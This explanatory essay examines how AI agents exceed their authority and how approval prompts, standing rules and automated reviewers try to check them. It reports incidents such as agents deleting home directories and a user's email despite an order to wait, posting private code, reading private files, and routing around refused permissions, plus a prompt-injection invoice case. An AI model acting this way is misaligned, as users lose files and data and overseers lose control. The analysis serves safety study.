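A misread instruction seems the least likely of these, because a request to correct page numbers is hard to read as a request to delete a syllabus. Perhaps Claude was replacing files with edited versions and something went wrong partway through. If so, it understood the request but chose a procedure that involved deletion and carried it out badly. This is a guess, and testing it would require a record of Claude's commands.

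### Which failures have a Berkeley counterpart?

The September deletion resembles a problem at Berkeley other than overtyping. In September, a name that seemed to belong to the test copy led to the live project. At Berkeley, users could store abbreviated commands in a file, and an abbreviation could select a different file after the directory changed. In both cases the computer could match the name to exactly one thing, and the mistake was assuming that the name still referred to another. The August deletion is similar if the agent misunderstood the path.

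If the agent instead left off the end of the path, the August deletion was a slip in its own command. A Berkeley user who typed RES instead of REL, and so ran RESET instead of RELEASE, made the same sort of mistake. Such a slip is harmless when the result doesn't name anything, but RESET was a command and the shortened path named the home directory.

The closest match to the extra Y in COPY is a fourth incident, also from August. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed that agents left unwanted files in /tmp, a folder for temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked Claude Fable to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clear it out afterwards. The hard part was to avoid deleting files that an agent was still using. Fable proposed code to detect running agents,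 but Guillemot told it the code was too complicated.

Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script. Anthropic's software flagged the script as risky and switched the work to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. While testing the script's safeguards, Opus 4.8 deleted Guillemot's 700 GB data folder, including a week's work. Tom's Hardware attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", in which two parts of a program use the same name for different stored values, so one part receives a value meant for the other.

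Overtyping had the same effect, since the extra Y pushed the old file's name into the place for the new one. An agent can make this kind of error without automatic completion, by putting a value in the wrong place itself. The Tenex escape key would not have helped Guillemot, since the shell was not guessing where a field ended.

An AI agent can misread what a user wants. The Berkeley executive could choose the wrong command or file, but it never inferred what a user wanted beyond the letters typed. None of these four incidents clearly began with a misreading of intent either. An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. In February 2026, one deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, after she had told it to wait. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) gives the loss of that instruction as the apparent reason.

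### How often do agents exceed their authority?

News reports can't show how common these failures are, because reporters don't write about agents that do routine tasks correctly. Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina measured a related problem in tests. They found that agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of runs (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, 2026).

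The researchers started with 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and used language models to help turn them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction from the user, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the instruction does not authorize. A run counts as "out of authorization" if the agent takes any action on the list, even if it does no harm.

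In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by finding the correct fix, but it also posts some of the user's code on the forum. This exceeds its authority, because the user had not allowed it to post from their account.

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol combination to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 combination. Another language model judged the runs, and its judgment about authorization matched a human's in 97 of the 100 runs that both examined.

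The researchers generalize too broadly when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Every task in the test contains a "trigger", something known to push agents past their instructions, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious text planted by a third party. Many everyday requests contain neither. But the test may miss some violations, because the judge looked only for the actions listed for each task.

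Some of the triggers resemble problems from the history of command completion. In one, a system has changed but its documentation or the agent's habits still match the old version. A Berkeley user who kept typing OLDF after one letter had become enough was in the same position. In another, a phrase has two workable readings and the user means only one. The Berkeley executive could detect two matches and wait for another letter, but an agent first has to notice the second reading. A third trigger is an instruction that states a goal without making clear where to stop, which was not a problem for an executive that carried out one command at a time. The 19.2% figure combines all 14 triggers, so it does not measure how often agents misunderstand requests.

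The table compares how often agents exceeded their authority under different conditions.

| Condition | Rate | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Unauthorized action does direct harm | 17.9% | It does no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious text | 17.6% | Ordinary pressures | 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent did not ask | 21.6% |

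The figures for harm are the most relevant to when an agent should act. If agents weighed the loss from a wrong action, they should have been much more careful when an unauthorized action could leak private data or destroy files. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the action did such harm, they were only slightly more careful when it did, and the difference could be due to chance.

Agents that asked a question exceeded their authority less often, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work. Asking may not be the reason, because an agent that recognizes a limit may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. The simulated user was also always available and consistent in its answers, which real users may not be.

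Coding agents show a similar tendency in another test. SmarterArticles describes *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University, which gave agents harmless requests and recorded what else they did. In its main example, Claude Code tidies up a folder by deleting every file it finds, including the only copy of a file of passwords or keys for a live system. This is close to "clear out the old reports", because the user wants the agent to delete something but the agent misjudges how much.

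### How errors add up over many steps

A Berkeley user who copied a file filled in a command and two names. An agent may take dozens of actions in response to one request. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the steps are independent. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

So an agent that makes one mistake per hundred steps would make at least one mistake in about 40% of these tasks. To complete 90% of them without error, it could make only about one mistake per 475 steps.

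Independence means that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. That is doubtful for agents. An agent that misreads "old" in "clear out the old reports" will probably get several later steps wrong too. Some tasks are also harder than others. Mistakes therefore tend to cluster in certain tasks, leaving more tasks without any than if mistakes were independent.

Suppose the agent still gets 1% of all steps wrong, but nine tasks in ten are easy and one is hard. Its error rate is 0.1% per step on the easy tasks and 9.1% on the hard ones. It will make a mistake on nearly every hard task but complete about 86% of all tasks without a mistake.

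The same average error rate can produce very different shares of tasks completed without a mistake. At 1% per step, an agent makes an average of half a mistake per 50-step task. If it never made more than one mistake per task, it would complete half of its tasks without a mistake. If it got either every step right or every step wrong in each task, it would complete 99% without a mistake. The 60% figure is therefore a useful warning about long tasks, but not a forecast.

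The calculation also assumes that mistakes stay uncorrected. If the agent corrects 80% of them, the error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance of ending with all 50 steps right rises to about 90%, again assuming independence. But if checking also leads the agent to spoil 0.5% of the steps that were right, the chance falls to about 71%. If the agent spoils more than about 0.8% of them, checking adds more mistakes than it removes.

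The August deletions show that this is a practical concern. One agent deleted a home directory while cleaning up what it took for its own mistake, and another deleted Guillemot's data while testing a safeguard. The cleanup and the test should have made the work safer, but each involved a command that could do more damage than the original task.

Self-correction also depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. An agent can fix a wrong page number later, but it can't recover a file after deleting the only copy. Because some mistakes can be fixed, the chance of disaster is lower than the 40% chance of making at least one mistake. An agent can also complete a task despite taking a wrong step along the way. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, but 19.1% of all completed runs included an unauthorized action.

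### What else is different about agents?

The Berkeley executive could only select from a list, so a mistake could do only so much. A surplus letter might select the wrong file to copy, but the executive would not add a deletion. An agent can take any action its tools allow, including steps the user never mentioned. Neither the developer who wanted a backup nor Baude had asked an agent to delete anything. A user who tries to list everything an agent must not do will therefore leave something out.

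Berkeley users could also see more of what was happening, because most wrong letters produced a question mark. An agent's mistake may produce no error message, since a command to delete the wrong folder is still valid. Even when the software displays each step, the user may not be watching. Baude was at lunch, and the developer in September would have had less than two minutes to notice the problem and stop it.

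Agents are less predictable too. The Berkeley executive made the same choice every time it was given the same letters and list of names. A language model can respond differently to the same request, and its behavior also depends on the harness, the software around it. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. BBN could show from the rules of Tenex that an extra letter would no longer move into the next field, but a developer who changes an agent usually has to run it many times to find out whether the change worked. Even then, the developer can show that the agent fails less often but can't guarantee that it won't fail.

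On the other hand, agents can use context that a program matching letters could not. A language model can recognize COPY Y OLDFIL NEWFIL as a command with a stray letter. An agent can also inspect a folder before deleting it, check whether a subfolder is a link, or look up which reports a newer version has replaced. It could avoid most of the errors that troubled Berkeley's users, and some that the Tenex escape key did not prevent, such as typing V instead of B and getting the wrong file.

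Context can also mislead an agent. One trigger that Zhang and colleagues use is an instruction that no longer applies but remains in the agent's memory. The Berkeley executive could not make that mistake, because it kept no record of users' past requests. Looking for context can also take an agent beyond its authority. In one run, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file, and reached its step limit before finishing the task.

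## Does requiring a person's approval prevent these failures?

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse a specific action the agent has already chosen. It can prevent a mistake if it shows what is wrong with the action and the user reads it, but often at least one of these conditions isn't met. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only about one in seven refused it.

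### Is the prompt more like the escape key or the period?

In Tenex, users pressed escape to ask the system to interpret what they had typed. An approval prompt lets the user stop an action, but it appears after the agent has guessed what the user wants and settled on that action. It is therefore closer to the period that let a completed command run at Berkeley.

The user's initial request is explicit but leaves the agent a lot to infer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. In one, a user told Claude Code to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared group of computers, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. In the other, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a Git project). The agent listed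 the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Both users had asked for help as deliberately as someone pressing escape in Tenex. But each press completed only one word, whereas a single request to an agent can cover decisions about where to look, which items match, and what to do with them.

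The approval prompt is also a weaker check than Berkeley's period. A Berkeley user had started typing the command and knew roughly what should appear on the paper, while an agent's user knows the goal but may not understand the command. Refusing also has less effect than it did at Berkeley, where cancelling a command ended it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents look for another way to proceed when a user refuses permission, so the same mistake may come back in a different form.

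### What does the user get to see?

Developers use four main designs, often in combination.

| Design | What the user sees | What a careful user can catch | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval per action | The next command, before it runs | A wrong file, recipient or amount | Harm that depends on earlier steps or on details the prompt leaves out |
| Approval of a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | A misread goal | Slips in carrying out the plan |
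| Standing permission | Nothing, once the user has set the rule | Whole kinds of action the user never wants | A permitted action aimed at the wrong thing |
| Preview with undo | A proposed or finished change, with a way back | Mistakes visible in the result | Changes that the user overlooks or the software can't reverse |

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old reports. If the agent first shows its plan to delete every report from before this year, the user can object to the date, or to deleting the reports instead of archiving them. A separate prompt for each file would show exactly which file the agent was about to delete, but the user might have to answer forty prompts, and none would include the agent's rule for choosing files.

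A standing permission is like the periods that Berkeley users could store in a file of commands. In both cases, the user confirms an action before anyone knows exactly what it will be.

Probably none of these designs would have prevented the September deletion through Windows junctions. The plan to rebuild the test copy was correct, and a prompt to delete the old test copy would have looked correct too. Approval could have helped only if the software had followed the links and listed the live files.

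Approving a plan comes closest to the Tenex arrangement, because the user asks for an interpretation, reads it, and then separately lets the work begin. Users also seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Greater care may not explain the whole difference, since a plan has more parts to disagree with and most single commands are routine.

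### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email. She let it work on her real inbox after using it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to Goldman (2026), who covered the case for *Fortune* the day Yue described it on X.

Yue told the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete. SmarterArticles quotes the rest of her instruction as "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting messages anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that her screenshots show her sending it instant messages ordering it to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

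Yue called this a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, attributes the instruction's failure to the size of the real inbox and mentions "compaction effects". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the software compacts it by replacing earlier parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success there were no evidence about the risk.

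The agent's later reply seems to contradict this explanation, but it doesn't show that the agent still had Yue's instruction while it was deleting her mail. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". She had just restated the instruction in her question, so the agent could have answered from that alone. Settling this would require a record of the text the model received before each deletion.

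This case is better documented than most of the file deletions, because Yue described it under her own name and posted screenshots. But it provides little evidence about approval prompts, because the agent never asked for approval, despite a written instruction to do so.

### Telling an agent to wait, or making it wait

A rule in the agent's instructions works only if the model still has it, interprets it correctly and follows it. Software between the agent and its tools can enforce the rule instead. When the agent tries to delete a message, the software holds the command until the user responds. Berkeley's period worked this way, since the executive would not run most commands without it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) draws the same distinction between instructions and software from Yue's case.

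*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares the two kinds of rule and proposes "informed abstention", in which an agent pauses before taking an action that is not yet justified. The agent identifies what is missing, then asks the user, makes one limited check, or hands the decision to a person. For example, if a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should stop and ask which Sarah, how much, and why.

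They tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios involving personnel records and computer systems. The agent lacked information or permission it needed in 120 scenarios, and the user had supplied it in the other 24. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of unjustified actions the system stopped, and the second is the percentage of authorized actions the agent completed.

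| Model | No rule | Rule in the instructions | Rule in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |

The written rule made GPT-4o safer, but it completed only one of the 24 authorized actions because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With the rule in the software, all seven models stopped more unjustified actions than with the written rule, and six completed more authorized ones. Llama completed two fewer, which is too small a difference to mean much.

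These are older models, and newer ones may follow written rules better. The software's rule also involved some interpretation. Checking whether a request includes an amount is mechanical, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian used a second language model to judge whether the user had authorized an action. That model can misinterpret what the user said, although it can't drop the rule halfway through a task.

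### How carefully do people read prompts?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 97% of the actions were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

The study with 1,053 testers is more informative because it included a command they should have refused. The testers worked on programming tasks and did not know which behavior the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

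People may be more careful with their own computers than the testers were in an environment set up for the study, where they had less to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Even so, the testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands, which makes approval a weak check.

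Reviewers of finished code show a similar trend over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They divided the 11,429 reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time. Approval rose from 27.9% in the group with the least experience to 42.4% in the group with the most, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

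The agents' code may have improved over the same seven months, in which case reviewers would have been right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They favor habit as the explanation because reviewers also wrote fewer comments, but better code would need fewer comments too. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* provide some support for habit, since they said they had grown less careful, clicked through prompts they recognized, and sometimes skipped review because of deadlines.

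Inattention is only one reason people approve too much. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action let 40.3% of the overreaching ones through.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Seven let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. If a user understands an action and approves it, the agent is no longer exceeding its authority. It's unclear from the study which participants wanted the extra help and which clicked without thinking. They also weren't spending real money.

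### Do standing rules work better?

Yan had another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For each, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

These participants saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but let more of the unrequested actions through. Their assistant carried out 148 of 245, or about 60%. It ran 15 of these automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when it asked. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one. But nothing in it suggests that people who see fewer prompts read each one more carefully.

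Programmers often set much looser rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python. That is close to unlimited permission, because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything.

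### What do experienced users do?

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and experienced users did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

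These users seem to have moved from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in. This can work well for someone who can recognize trouble and easily restore their files. But it depends on the user being there and the stop command working. Yue was watching her agent but couldn't stop it from her phone, and the September deletion took only 103 seconds.

Some people turn approval prompts off because they find answering them too daunting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had allowed all actions in advance, which programmers call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). Otherwise, they could have had to answer hundreds of prompts in one session. Because these are all reports of problems, they don't show how often the mode leads to harm.

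### What should a prompt show?

The same analysis found 31 reports in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command. For example, running "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions, and the prompt shows only the command.

Even a complete description of the next action can be misleading. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the full invoices.

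Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe actions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
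| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version would tell the user that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. People approved fewer unsafe actions with this version than with the log, but the difference could be due to chance. The benefit of showing more information is clearer, though people took twice as long to decide. Stating the consequence didn't help when the problem ran through several intermediate steps. People approved seven of 30 such actions with either version.

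Half of the actions in this study were unsafe, and nobody had to judge more than 12. Someone who approves harmless actions all day would probably catch fewer of the unsafe ones. The software also has to work out each action's consequence correctly. In a separate test, the researchers' system detected 89% of violations, and a user would have had no warning about the rest.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also want approval requests to name the exact action and what it will change, instead of asking "are you sure?" In the August home-directory case, a prompt saying that the command would remove all the developer's documents and settings would have helped if the developer had read it. The words OLD FILE served a similar purpose on the 940.

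### Checking a spreadsheet one step at a time

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called PISTA that combines a plan, a pause after each step, and a way back. It runs inside Microsoft Excel and works as follows:

1. PISTA shows an overview of the actions it plans to take and an editable list of decisions, such as how to handle missing values.
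2. It carries out one step and pauses. The user sees an explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills.
3. The user can continue, ask a question, or correct that step without starting again.
4. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA works those out again in a separate branch and keeps the original, so that the user can compare them.

The editable list lets the user correct the agent's inferences before they affect the spreadsheet. An approval prompt for one formula would come too late, because the formula might correctly carry out a wrong decision.

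Sixteen people used both PISTA and a version without these features. With PISTA, they found an average of 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75 without the features, and completed 53% of the required parts of the task, compared with 50%. These differences are small for a study of this size. They could also explain the agent's work in more detail with PISTA, and most felt more ownership over the result.

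They also trusted PISTA more, which could be a problem because people who know they can inspect every step may feel safe enough not to. One participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work.

### Which actions need a person?

Most products decide whether to ask for approval based on the type of action, so every deletion prompts the user, whether the agent is deleting its own scratch file or someone's home directory. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to judge each action separately. The model uses the user's request, the agent's previous steps, the proposed action, and any notes about the user's preferences to decide whether to execute the action, ask the user, or refuse.

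Asking is useful when an action is fine if the user wants it, since only the user can say whether they do. Refusing is for actions that are harmful whatever the user says. A system that labels actions only "safe" or "unsafe" has to treat both kinds the same way.

SAFETY SENTRY assigns a probability to each of its three choices. If refusing is at least as probable as each of the others, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

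q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

It executes the action if q reaches a threshold and asks if it doesn't. A company can raise the threshold where mistakes do more harm, much as the cost rule for asking recommends. The threshold with the best balance was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a system that handled support requests. But q measures how strongly the model prefers executing to asking, not the chance that the action is right, so the cost rule can't set the threshold directly.

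On 1,436 test actions, SAFETY SENTRY asked unnecessarily about 5% of those it should have executed, and executed 5% of those it should have asked about. These rates were 8% and 27% for GPT-5.5, and 14% and 15% for Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison favors SAFETY SENTRY because it was trained on thousands of examples labeled by the same method as the test. On an email service that was not in its training data, it asked unnecessarily 16% of the time and failed to ask 8% of the time. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 on that service were 12% and 21%.

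These figures measure whether the system sends the right actions to a person. They don't include what the person then does, and a user who approves everything would cancel most of the benefit.

### The case for fewer prompts

If people approve nearly everything, most prompts take up time without preventing much harm. They can also lead users to turn off all protection. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

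In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users. In this mode, a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions that could do real damage and blocks those it judges too risky or outside what the user wanted. The agent then has to find a safer way or ask the user. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

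Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had deliberately shown its testers, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to the automatic check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. When people review commands as those testers did, approving each one by hand adds almost nothing to the automatic check.

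Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so the mode may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent work longer without stopping.

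The automatic reviewer is weakest when it has to judge what a user meant. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When the reviewer missed an action, it had usually recognized the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. For example, if a user said to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), the reviewer might take this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The agent and its reviewer can therefore misread the same request in the same way.

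Anthropic concedes that someone who reads every command carefully may be worse off in auto mode, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. That seems reasonable, because a person who sees three prompts a week about a live database is more likely to read them than one who sees 100 a day about scratch files. Yan's results show, however, that fewer prompts alone don't guarantee more care.

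### Where the instructions run out

Fewer prompts leave more to the agent's own judgment. OpenAI addresses this in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the new version, which bases its guidance on faithfulness to human intent. A model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of what they value. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it believes that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

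An agent that follows this guidance should realize that someone who wants the old reports cleared out probably doesn't want to lose the only copy of a report that is still in use. But an agent can also go too far in pursuing what the user values, as when one posted a user's code on a public forum to help fix an error.

The reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode applies a stricter test, treating anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The two approaches can work together if the agent uses its judgment to decide what to propose and separate software decides whether the proposal needs the user's permission. The agent could then work out that it should probably remove the reports from before this year, but it would still have to show the user a list of them before deleting anything.
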